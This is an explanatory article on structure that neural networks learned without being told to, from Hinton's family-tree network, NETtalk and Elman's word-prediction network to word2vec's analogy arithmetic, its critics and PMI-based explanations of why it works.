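# Unplanned learned structure found in neural networks before large language models

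## What a network is trained to do and what it learns on the way

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Its designers choose the wiring, the examples and a measure of success, but nobody writes the intermediate steps. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the program scores well. Since the 1980s researchers have examined trained networks to find out what steps they learned, and have repeatedly found patterns that match something in the world, though no designer put them there. Later examples include lists of numbers that represent words and can be used to solve analogies by arithmetic, and a single number that tracks how positive or negative a product review is. The earliest examples are far smaller, and much of the subject's vocabulary is easiest to learn from them.

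Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, gives the basic definitions. A unit (or neuron; the two words mean the same here) holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the program takes the activation of every unit that feeds into this one, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products:

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + …

Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds the results. A fixed S-shaped curve, y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The input layer of units holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers in between are hidden. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) defines hidden units as those "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task". The designer chooses the inputs and the desired outputs but does not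 specify what the hidden units should compute, so unplanned structure can form there.

### A network that answers questions about relatives

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) taught a small network two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network receives a person and one of twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew or niece) and must produce the related person. The two trees yield 104 facts. A few have more than one right answer, and the network must then give them all. For example, given Colin and "aunt", it must produce both Margaret and Jennifer.

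The coding is deliberately uninformative. Each person and each relation has its own input unit, so a question consists of two input units at 1 and the rest at 0. Each person also has an output unit. The coding makes Colin no more like his sister Charlotte than like Roberto, an Italian two generations older. The 24 person inputs feed six hidden units, and the twelve relation inputs feed six others. Both groups feed a middle layer of twelve units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds the 24 outputs.

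What the network has to improve is its training objective, in this case a total error:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is the activation of an output unit, d is the value it should have, and the sum runs over all output units and all training facts. The weights start as small random numbers. A procedure called back-propagation works backwards from the outputs to calculate how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, the network answered all 100 correctly.

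Hinton used the other four facts as a test. He ran the whole procedure twice from different random weights, and one network got all four right while the other got three. An answer counted as right only if the correct output unit was above 0.5 and every other output unit was below it. Eight answers are a small test, and the margins were narrower than on the training facts. Still, rote association would have done badly. In training, the person in a held-out question had never appeared with the correct answer but had appeared with other answers, so the raw correlations favored wrong answers.

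To see how the network did this, Hinton looked at the six hidden units that receive input from the person units. Only one person unit is on at a time, so a hidden unit's activity depends only on the weight from that person and a constant. The 24 weights into a hidden unit therefore show how it groups all 24 people. Three of the hidden units encoded features that were neither inputs nor outputs of the network. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation at three levels, with the middle generation at an intermediate activation. A third encoded the branch of the family.

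Human readers give these features their names. Hinton suggested dropping the question of whether the network understands what "old" means. In his account, a unit divides the people into two groups, and this division may or may not help express the regularities of the family.

The design encouraged the network to learn useful features. Six units are too few to give each of 24 people a separate unit, so the network had to use what Hinton calls a distributed representation, a pattern over several units in which each unit helps represent many people. In the 1989 survey, Hinton describes the narrow layer as a bottleneck built to force such patterns, and says the simulation aimed to test whether their components would match the important features of the domain. So Hinton hoped for useful features but did not specify which ones.

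### Why lowering the error produces shared features

The error formula does not include nationality, but a unit can learn to represent it because the slope that moves each weight is a sum with one term for every training fact. Changes that help with dozens of facts add up, while changes that help with one fact and hurt another mostly cancel out. In these trees every relative of an Italian is Italian, so a unit that carries nationality forward can rule out twelve of the 24 possible answers on every question. No feature tied to one person could rule out as many. Hinton calls a small rule of this sort a micro-inference. Another example is that the father of someone in the middle generation belongs to the oldest generation. Together, a few such rules determine most of the answers, including answers to questions outside the training set.

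After every update the program shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent, so a weight stayed large only if it continued to help reduce the error. This made the result easier to interpret.

What a network learns to represent depends on what its objective rewards, which need not be what people find salient. None of the six person units in Hinton's network encoded sex, which he called "initially surprising", since sex is among the first things anyone would mention about a relative. This is probably because "aunt" already implies a woman and "nephew" a man, so knowing the sex of the person in the question doesn't help predict the answer. One of the six relation units did nothing except predict the sex of the answer. Hinton noted that including "spouse" in the list of relations would have created more pressure to encode the sex of the person in the question too.

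Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, later worked out the argument exactly for a simplified case, a network without the S-shaped curve. Their toy example has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and asks for the properties of each. A standard piece of matrix algebra, the singular value decomposition, breaks the table of items and properties into separate distinctions, each with a strength *s* that measures how much of the table it explains. Animal against plant is stronger than bird against fish or flower against tree. If a distinction starts at a tiny value ε, the time training takes to bring it close to full strength is about

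t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ is a constant that depends on the size of the steps and the number of examples. Double the strength and the time roughly halves. Broad distinctions thus arrive first, each in a fairly sudden rise, and finer ones follow. The derivation assumes small starting weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs as well as the missing curve, so it does not carry over directly to the family trees, but it gives precise form to the idea that gradient descent favours whatever many examples share.

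### Units, directions and two ways to test them

The same mathematics affects where one should look for a concept in a network. The six activations that stand for Colin form a vector, a list of numbers that represents a point in six-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space, and a direction is any weighted combination of the axes. In Saxe and colleagues' solution, training determines the positions of the points relative to one another, but their overall orientation is random. Rotating all the points together and adjusting the outgoing weights to match would not change the outputs, so a concept could sit on one unit or be spread equally over two without affecting what the network does.

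Hinton's network applies an S-shaped function to each unit separately, so rotations of its internal representation are no longer interchangeable, and nationality, generation and branch of the family were mostly represented by single units. But weight decay sometimes split one feature between two units, because two weights of half the size have a smaller sum of squares than one whole weight.

Researchers can read features off the weights when every input unit stands for one nameable person, but larger networks call for other tools. A *probe* is a simple model, often only a weighted sum with a threshold, that a researcher trains to read a chosen concept from a network's activations. In the family-tree network, a probe could test whether some direction across the six person units separates men from women even though no single unit does. If it succeeded on people left out of the probe's training,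 that would be evidence that the information is present, but not that later layers use it.

*Ablation* tests whether a network uses a particular part. The researcher removes the part, or sets it to zero, and measures what changes. If the nationality unit matters as much as its weights suggest, fixing it at zero should make the network give similar answers to an English question and its Italian counterpart. Hinton saw a hint of this even in the intact network, which on each of the four test questions had a slight tendency to activate the corresponding person in the other tree.

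### Vowels in NETtalk and word classes in Elman's network

Twenty-four invented relatives give little basis for general conclusions. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network for the messier problem of converting English spelling into speech sounds. Its input is a seven-letter window that moves along the text, with 29 units for each position. These connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units that describe the sound of the middle letter by its articulation (where in the mouth it forms, whether it is voiced) and its stress. After training on 1,024 words of a child's speech, NETtalk got 95 per cent of the sounds right, and 78 per cent on a further 439 words from the same child.

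To study the hidden layer, Sejnowski and Rosenberg used a version of the network trained on the 1,000 most common words in a dictionary. For each of 79 pairings of letter and sound, such as *c* pronounced as *k*, they averaged the activation of each of the 80 hidden units. A clustering program then grouped the resulting 79 vectors by distance. Vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowels were then grouped by letter, while the consonants were grouped more by similarity of sound.

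Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different each time, but the hierarchies agreed except in some details. Individual units were less informative. One responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match units across networks by function. This is roughly what one would expect from the argument about rotation, in which the arrangement of points stays stable while the axes change. They also damaged a network by adding random amounts of up to 0.5, in either direction, to all its weights, whose average size was 0.8. Performance barely suffered. This test is related to ablation but cruder, since it shows that the knowledge is spread out but not what any particular part contributes.

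Verschure (1992), in *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, argues that the designers had supplied nearly all of the vowel–consonant split themselves. The output units describe sounds by articulatory features, and Verschure counted how often each feature is used for vowels and for consonants. The features that code about 95 per cent of the vowels code only about 5 per cent of the consonants, and vice versa, so the target patterns could have been sorted into the two classes before training began. This objection seems right for the vowel–consonant split, because the hidden layer reproduced a division already present in the desired outputs. It has less force against the finer groupings, such as vowels by letter.

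Verschure thought the same circularity would turn up in other networks with supposedly emergent properties. Hinton's family trees resist the charge better, because their outputs make all people equally unlike one another, and nationality exists only in the pattern of who is related to whom. (A critic could reply that Hinton chose that pattern too.)

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, removed the descriptive labels. The network reads a stream of words and has to predict the next one, so the correct answer is always the word that comes next in the text. Elman's program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, with no marks between sentences. The network had one input unit per word and 150 hidden units. At every step it also received a copy of the hidden units' previous activations, which gave it a memory of earlier words. Exact prediction is impossible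 because many words may follow "woman", so a fair test compares the network's outputs with how often each word follows a given opening. The outputs came close to those frequencies, with an average cosine of 0.916 between the two, where 1 means the same proportions.

Elman then averaged the hidden activations for each word and clustered the 29 resulting vectors. Verbs separated from nouns. The verbs divided by whether they take an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, with humans apart from animals and breakable things apart from food. Tony Plate, a colleague, pointed out that averaging might produce tidy clusters even in a network that had learned nothing, because hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow similar words. Elman responded by clustering all of the more than 27,000 individual activation patterns, and no occurrence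 of any word ended up on another word's branch. This makes it unlikely that averaging produced the clusters, although analyzing an untrained network the same way would have been a more direct control.

In a further test, Elman froze the weights and replaced "man" throughout with a new word, "zog". The vector for "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. Only the surrounding words indicated what sort of word "zog" was, so its position must reflect context.

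A form of Verschure's question also applies to Elman's network. Categories such as human noun and verb of eating never appeared in its inputs or targets, but Elman's sentence generator used such categories to decide which words could go together. From prediction alone, the network recovered the categories used to generate its data. This is a real achievement, but a more modest one than finding word classes in ordinary English.

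### What "unplanned" can mean

People who call such a finding unplanned may mean any of three things. The simplest is that the structure was *not specified*, meaning that neither the objective nor the labels included it. Nationality in the family trees network meets this standard, as do the noun and verb categories in Elman's network. NETtalk's vowel category meets the standard only if we apply it loosely, because the labels came close to specifying that category. Specification is therefore a matter of degree, and judging it requires inspecting the inputs, the targets and the source of the data.

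The early cases give little support to the stronger claim that nobody was looking for the structure. Hinton built a bottleneck to see whether features would form, Sejnowski and Rosenberg clustered the hidden layer to test a hypothesis about how it was organised, and Elman asked in advance whether a network could learn the abstract structure behind word order.

*Surprise* depends on what the finder expected, so a structure that nobody specified can still be unsurprising to researchers who were looking for it. Hinton reported only one surprise about the six person units, which was that they did not encode the person's sex. Elman described some results as unexpected. Such remarks are usually the only evidence of surprise, and because scientists write them after the event, they deserve less weight than a description of the training data.

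A feature, which is a regularity in a network's activations, also differs from an ability, which is something the network can do with an input. The nationality unit is a feature, and correctly answering a held-out question about an aunt is an ability. A network can have either one without an obvious counterpart. Elman's network separates nouns from verbs internally, but it cannot classify a word on request because it only outputs a prediction of the next word. Elman found the classes by clustering the network's activations. NETtalk pronounces words well, although most of its hidden units have no clear individual meaning. All three networks were trained for their main abilities, which were naming relatives, pronouncing letters and predicting words, and only their features were unplanned.

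## Word vectors that solve analogies by arithmetic

Elman's network learned word classes from sentences that a program had generated. Two decades later, researchers were training networks of much the same design on real text, and about ten thousand times as much of it. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined networks trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. As in Elman's network, each of the 82,000 words in the vocabulary has its own input unit, so a word's whole contribution to the hidden layer is the list of weights leading out of that unit. This list, 80 to 640 numbers long depending on the network, is the *word vector* or embedding.

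The discovery was that pairs of words related in the same way can have nearly the same *offset*, the difference between their two vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "apples" from the vector for "apple" gives nearly the same list of numbers as subtracting "cars" from "car". The pair "man" and "woman" seemed to share an offset with "king" and "queen", which suggested that a program could solve an analogy by adding the offset from one pair to the vector of a new word.

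### The arithmetic, with small numbers

To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", the program computes

y = b − a + c

and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y. The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their products, place by place, divided by both lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a tiny network had learned these made-up vectors, all of length 3:

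- man = (−1, 2, −2)
- woman = (−2, 2, 1)
- king = (2, 2, 1)
- queen = (2, −1, 2)
- apple = (1, −2, 2)

The analogy "man is to woman as king is to what?" gives y = woman − man + king = (1, 2, 4). The cosine of y is 0.73 with "king", 0.58 with "queen", 0.44 with "woman", 0.36 with "apple" and −0.36 with "man". The closest word is "king", but the standard program excludes the three words in the question, so it returns "queen".

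If the two offsets were identical, y would equal the vector for "queen" and the rule would be unnecessary. Here the offset from "man" to "woman" is (−1, 0, 3) and the one from "king" to "queen" is (0, −3, 1). They have the same length, but the cosine between them is only 0.3.

### The first scores

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig wrote 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". The best vectors, which combined several networks into 1,600 numbers per word, got 39.6 per cent right. They scored 62 per cent on verbs, 29 per cent on nouns and 24 per cent on adjectives. Random guessing would get a small fraction of one per cent. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives vectors from word counts, scored at most 16.5 per cent using the same text. The networks' advantage depended on size, since the smallest, with 80 numbers per word, scored 16.2 per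 cent.

A second test covered 69 semantic relations and supplied all four words. The program had to rank word pairs by how well they fit a relation, for example how well "dish : bowl" matches "clothing : shirt". It scored each pair by the cosine between b − a + c and the given fourth word, so it didn't have to search for a word or exclude any. The average rank correlation with the reference order was 0.275, which is low but higher than the 0.230 of the best earlier system.

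### word2vec's two training tasks

After Mikolov moved to Google, he, Corrado and colleagues simplified the network. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), they removed the hidden layer, which applied an S-shaped curve and took up most of the computation, and proposed two training tasks. The resulting software became known as word2vec.

In the first task, *continuous bag of words*, the program moves through the text and hides one word at a time. It predicts the hidden word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it, so the order of those eight words makes no difference. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors to make the correct word more probable.

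In the second task, *skip-gram*, the program instead takes one word and predicts its neighbours. For each word, it draws a random number R between 1 and 10 and uses the R words on each side as targets. In "the farmer sold two old horses", with "sold" as the current word and R = 2, the targets are "the", "farmer", "two" and "old". Close neighbours are targets more often than distant ones, so they influence the training more.

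Computing a probability for every word in a vocabulary of a million is slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this step with *negative sampling*. Each word gets two vectors, one for its role as the current word and one for its role as a neighbour. For a current word with vector v and a real neighbour with vector u, training increases

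log σ(u·v) + Σ log σ(−uᵢ·v)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve and the dot stands for the sum of products. The uᵢ belong to between two and twenty words drawn at random, depending on the amount of text. The first term makes real neighbours score high, and the second makes random words score low. The program also skips most occurrences of very common words. With the usual setting, it drops about 97 per cent of the occurrences of a word that makes up one per cent of the text.

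Neither task contains an analogy, a grammatical label or a statement that Paris is a capital. To test the vectors, the Google team wrote 19,544 questions of 14 types. Five types, with 8,869 questions, count as semantic (capitals, currencies, cities and their states, male and female words), and nine types, with 10,675 questions, as syntactic. Only an exact match counted, so a synonym was an error. Four kinds of network, trained on the same 320 million words with 640 numbers per word, scored as follows:

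| Network | Semantic questions, % right | Syntactic questions, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 |
| Feedforward network with a hidden layer | 23 | 53 |
| Continuous bag of words | 24 | 64 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 |

Skip-gram reached 66 per cent on semantic questions and 65 per cent on syntactic ones after training on six billion words with 1,000 numbers per word. Accuracy was 72 per cent on a separate test of 3,218 questions about phrases, such as cities and their ice hockey teams, after training on 33 billion words. The errors are often near misses. Given "Japan is to sushi", the vectors produced "bratwurst" for Germany but "tapas" for France, and they returned "plutonium" for the chemical symbol of uranium.

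The 19,544 questions contain far fewer separate facts, because they were made by pairing up entries from short lists. A list of 68 American cities, for example, yielded about 2,500 questions. The semantic half is mostly geographical, with capitals and American cities accounting for about 85 per cent of it. The type that includes "king" and "queen" has 506 questions.

### Whether anyone was looking for offsets

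The Microsoft paper calls the vectors "surprisingly good" at capturing regularities and describes its results as by-products of training on text. In TU Delft's *Uncovering the pioneering journey of Word2Vec and the state of AI science*, an interview from about a decade later, Mikolov recalls wanting to impress Geoffrey Zweig, who supervised his internship and had doubts about neural networks. Mikolov tried the arithmetic privately, then asked Zweig which word would be closest to king − man + woman. Zweig called it a rather silly idea, and Mikolov showed him the answer on the screen. Mikolov also recalls leaving out the input word, "or else you would often end where you started".

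Mikolov tested a hunch that others had had before him. In a 2008 email that he later posted online, Hinton told a colleague at Brown University that his group's word vectors could do analogies "in a very dumb way": add B − A to C and take the closest vector that is not A, B or C. His example was "is" to "was" as "are" to "were". He posted the exchange as a lesson that good ideas should be published. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) trace the geometry to 1973 work in psychology by Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who placed concepts as points in a space and solved analogies by completing a parallelogram.

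Mikolov and colleagues at Google state that they developed the word2vec architectures to maximize the accuracy of these vector operations, so the offsets had become a goal. The training objective still did not directly specify them, since it had no term for relations between words. But the designers compared networks by their analogy scores and favored those that scored well, which is a mild form of planning. The recurrent network from Microsoft is therefore a better example of unplanned structure, even though its scores were lower.

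### What the excluded words hide

The formula in the Microsoft paper searches over all words, but the Google paper mentions in brackets that the program excludes the question words. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the effect of keeping the question words in the search, using skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. The nearest word to b − a + c was c itself in 93 per cent of cases and b in another 5 per cent.

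Linzen concedes that a person solving an analogy would also rule out the question words, but excluding them makes the score harder to interpret. If "queen" is the nearest neighbour of "king", a program that ignores "man" and "woman" will still answer correctly once "king" is excluded. This shortcut works in the made-up vectors above, where "queen" has a cosine of 0.44 with "king" and "apple" has 0.

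Linzen therefore ran the shortcuts as baselines. The full method averaged 0.60 across the 14 types. Taking the nearest neighbour of c scored about 0.24, and taking the word nearest to b + c, without subtracting a, scored about 0.31. About half of the score required the subtraction, but that share varied greatly by type. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone scored 0.70, and moving in the opposite direction from the offset still scored 0.45, so a high score on plurals mainly shows that "banana" and "bananas" have similar vectors. The shortcuts did poorly on superlatives, so success there is better evidence of a real offset.

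Linzen also reversed the questions. An offset that leads from a city to its state should lead back when its sign is changed. Accuracy on American cities fell from 0.69 to 0.17, partly because a state like Illinois has many cities and no single offset can reach all of them. But accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 0.90 to 0.53, although each country in that set has only one capital.

### Which relations work

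Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each and 98,000 questions. Their vectors came mainly from GloVe, a method similar to word2vec that uses counts of how often words occur together. When the words in the question were excluded as possible answers, accuracy was 0.59 for inflections such as "strong" and "stronger", 0.26 for encyclopedic facts such as capitals and animal sounds, and 0.08 for derived words such as "home" and "homeless". Accuracy was also low for synonyms and antonyms. It fell steadily as the distance between the third word in the question and the right answer grew.

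One example shows how irregular the offsets between word vectors are. The task was to get from "marry" to "remarry" using the offset between another verb and its "re-" form. Of ten such pairs, only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. "Acquire" and "reacquire" gave "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" gave "betrothed", and "appear" and "reappear" gave "marries". The starting word and the target were the same each time, so the differences must come from the offsets.

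The exclusion rule can also make a question impossible to answer correctly. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the correct answer is "white", which the rule excludes.

Word vectors contain some relations that a single offset cannot extract, so a poor score does not mean the information is missing. Rogers and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the kind of word wanted, such as words for women, and then picked the word in that class closest to "king". This method, essentially a probe combined with a search for neighbours, scored much higher than the offset method, and did equally well when the question words were allowed as answers. However, the classifier only helps when the answers form a coherent class, which synonyms do not.

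### The case for real offsets

In the most careful defence, *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) accept the criticism of the test and instead measure whether offsets between correctly matched words are more alike than offsets between mismatched ones. The mismatched pairs are needed because countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so any offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, even from France to Beijing. The vectors encode which capital belongs to which country only if France–Paris resembles China–Beijing more than France–Beijing resembles China–Paris.

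Their score is 0.5 when matched and shuffled pairs look the same and 1 when they separate completely. For word2vec it was 0.85 for inflections, 0.68 for derived words, 0.56 for encyclopedic facts and 0.54 for relations such as synonymy. Shuffled controls scored 0.50. So word2vec's offsets capture grammatical relations well but facts about the world only weakly. The famous capital-city examples depend heavily on the two regions, since the average cosine between encyclopedic offsets was 0.198 for true pairs and still 0.170 after shuffling.

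The same measurements explain why the question word wins so often. Rogers and colleagues thought the offsets were too small to move c very far. Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, and that the problem is their direction. If all vectors have length one, the right answer d is closer to y than c is only when

(b − a)·(d − c) > 1 − cos(c, d)

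In words, the agreement between the two offsets must exceed the gap between c and d, which it seldom does. Even for inflections, the average cosine between offsets was 0.295, an angle of about 73 degrees. When the question words were allowed as answers, word2vec's accuracy on inflections dropped from 0.69 to 0.10. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, conclude that the directions are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than expected by chance.

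### Offsets in newer models

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, whereas a large language model computes a new one at every layer and in every context. Large language models solve analogies well when asked, but this does not show that they represent relations as vector offsets. Liu and colleagues gave six recent models 846 analogy problems and found that people rated most models' answers slightly higher than human ones. The models' answers also fitted parallelograms in GloVe's vector space better than the human answers did. Because this test used GloVe's vectors and not the models' own, it does not show how the models arrived at their answers.

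Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested Llama-2-7b, a fairly small language model that Meta released in 2023. They fed it each word from the original word2vec questions after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and did the arithmetic on the activations at the last position. The nearest neighbour was the right answer 47 per cent of the time. They suspected that other information in the activations, such as spelling, was interfering. Attention heads are components that copy information from one position in a text to another, and some of them copy the meanings of words. When the researchers passed the activations through weights from 80 of these meaning-copying heads, accuracy rose to 80 per cent. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model did when it was shown five examples and asked for the answer. Heads that copy exact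 spellings worked better for pairs like "code" and "coding".

The candidates were only the words in each task, which makes these scores easier to achieve than in word2vec's search through a whole vocabulary. However, the question words remained candidates, and they often accounted for the errors on verb forms. No training could fix the failure on opposites, because the same offset would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and from "impossible" to "possible", and only an offset of zero does both.

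Offsets become nearly exact when the data consist of interchangeable parts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports tests on networks trained on short sequences of digits. The vector for 2 1 7, minus that for 3 1 0, plus that for 3 5 0, should equal the vector for 2 5 7, because the calculation replaces the middle 1 with a 5. The correct sequence ranked first 99.2 per cent of the time. Replacing a digit changes nothing else in the sequence, whereas "remarry" differs from "marry" in more than the prefix.

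## Why word-vector arithmetic works

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near which others in its training text, so any explanation of the offsets has to start from a table of how often each pair of words appears together.

A raw count means little until one compares it with chance. Suppose a text yields a million pairs of a word and a neighbour, with "king" as the word in 1,000 of them and "throne" as the neighbour in 2,000. If the two were unrelated, about 2 pairs would combine them. If 40 pairs do, they occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of a word w and a neighbour c is the logarithm of this ratio:

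PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all pairs that consist of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain w and c respectively. For "king" and "throne", the PMI is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. A PMI of zero means two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often than that.

### The table behind word2vec

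Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed in 2014 that word2vec's negative sampling aims at exactly this quantity. Let x be the product of the word vector of w and the neighbour vector of c. Let A be the number of times the pair occurs in the text, and B the number of times the program draws c as a random neighbour for w. All the terms of the training objective that contain x add up to

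A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x)

The slope of this expression is A σ(−x) − B σ(x), which is zero when σ(x)/σ(−x) equals A/B. For the S-shaped curve σ, that ratio is e^x, so the best value of x is log(A/B). If the program draws k random neighbours for every real one, in proportion to their frequency, then B is k times the number of pairs that chance predicts. Therefore

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

With k = 5, the product for "king" and "throne" should be log(20/5), or about 1.4.

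The PMI table has a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Levy and Goldberg's experiments on Wikipedia had 189,533 of each, which makes about 36 billion cells. Word2vec in effect fits two much smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors, so that their products reproduce the large one. This is called matrix factorisation, and here it is implicit because the program never builds the large table.

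The derivation assumes that each product can take its best value independently of the others, which can require as many numbers per vector as there are words. With only a few hundred numbers per vector, the products can't all reach their best values. An error on a common pair increases the training loss more than the same error on a rare pair, because A and B are larger for common pairs.

### The ratio condition

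Suppose that king − man + woman = queen holds exactly, and take the product of both sides with the neighbour vector of some context word c. Each product is a PMI minus log k, and the log k terms cancel. PMI(w, c) also equals log [P(c | w)/P(c)], where P(c | w) is the probability of finding c next to w, so P(c) cancels as well. This leaves

P(c | king) / P(c | man) = P(c | queen) / P(c | woman)

for every context word c. In other words, the change in a neighbour's probability from "man" to "king" must match the change from "woman" to "queen". The reverse also holds if the neighbour vectors point in enough different directions to fill the space. The designers of GloVe had proposed the condition as an intuition, and Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved it for word2vec on the assumption that the vectors reproduce the table without error.

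Four words and three contexts are enough to see it work. These made-up figures give the number of times each context word appears among 1,000 neighbours:

| Word | throne | he | she |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| king | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| woman | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| queen | 20 | 5 | 40 |

From "man" to "king" the three figures change by factors of 20, 0.5 and 0.8. From "woman" to "queen" they change by the same factors, although the figures themselves are quite different. Now suppose that in the text as a whole "throne" makes up 1 in 1,000 neighbours, and "he" and "she" 10 each. Dividing by these and taking logarithms to base 2, which only changes the scale, gives the PMI rows:

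- man = (1, 2, 0)
- king = (5.32, 1, −0.32)
- woman = (0, 0, 2.32)
- queen = (4.32, −1, 2)

The sum king − man + woman is (4.32, −1, 2), which is the row for "queen".

Real text is less regular. "Queen" can also mean a chess piece, a bee or a rock band. If those uses halved the figure for "throne" near "queen" from 20 to 10, the first number in the row for "queen" would drop to 3.32 and the vectors would no longer form a parallelogram.

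### Analogies from counts alone

If the rows of the PMI table already contain the parallelogram, finding it should not require a neural network. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, tested this on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. They represented each word by its row of PMI values, with negative values set to zero. Each column stood for a neighboring word in one of four positions, two before the represented word and two after, so each row had about 758,000 entries, of which an average of 1,595 were nonzero.

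The usual arithmetic on these rows answered 29 per cent of the Microsoft questions and 45 per cent of the Google questions, against 54 and 63 per cent for word2vec trained on the same text. Levy and Goldberg then noticed why the counts lagged. For vectors of length one, searching for the word nearest to b − a + c is the same as searching for the word x that maximizes

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)

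One large similarity can outweigh the other terms in this sum. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", both methods gave "Mosul", because Mosul is so similar to Baghdad that its weak similarity to England hardly mattered. Multiplying a candidate's similarities to Baghdad and England, then dividing by its similarity to London, balances the terms and gives "Iraq". With this change, the counts scored 57 and 68 per cent, and word2vec scored 59 and 67.

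People can also interpret the rows. Multiplying the row for "woman" by the row for "queen", entry by entry, picks out the neighbours they share. The highest-scoring are mostly names of historical queens, such as Adeliza and Nzinga, and the most frequent include "she", "her" and common women's names. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the neural method preserves patterns in the counts and "is not discovering novel patterns".

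That conclusion is a little too strong for grammar, because although the patterns were in the text, the method of compressing it affects how many of them are preserved. The count rows recorded the position of each neighbour, which word2vec ignores. In the factorisation paper, whose rows left out positions, counts still did slightly better than word2vec on the Google questions (at best 66 per cent against 62), but they reached only 47 per cent against 63 on the purely grammatical Microsoft questions. Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec gains from the extra weight it gives to common pairs, since grammatical forms depend on common neighbours such as "the" and "will".

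### Three attempts at a full explanation

The text must satisfy the ratio condition for the arithmetic to work, but the condition doesn't explain why the ratios should match, or why the parallelogram should remain when a few hundred numbers replace a row of nearly 190,000.

In 2016, Arora and co-authors proposed an explanation that models writing as a random walk, in which a point representing the current topic drifts over a sphere and makes words with nearby vectors more likely. If the word vectors also spread evenly in all directions, the product of two word vectors approximates their PMI, and the compression dampens departures from the ratio condition. But Ethayarajh and colleagues cite measurements showing that word2vec's vectors are not evenly spread. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, add that an even spread would make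 all the main directions of the PMI table equally strong, whereas in real text their strengths vary widely. They also doubt that meanings would first occupy a featureless sphere and only then happen to satisfy the ratio condition.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, dispensed with the sphere and started from paraphrase. A word paraphrases a set of words if it has the same neighbours as the set does when all its members appear together, as "king" might for "man" and "royal". In Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, the simplest case reads

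PMI({a, b}, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + error

The error is zero if a and b occur independently, both in general and near c. An analogy works if "king" and "woman" together have the same neighbours as "man" and "queen" together, and if the errors from dependence between words are small or cancel out.

This identity is appealing because it is exact and needs few assumptions about the text. It does require that any small set of words has some chance of appearing in one window. Most sets never appear together in a window of a few words, so the terms are hard to estimate. Allen and Hospedales also assume, without proving it for word2vec, that compression roughly preserves sums of rows. The larger doubt is whether the errors are small when analogies succeed. Ethayarajh and colleagues complained of a lack of systematic evidence, and Fournier and Dunbar rejected the account after breaking the error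 into its parts to test it.

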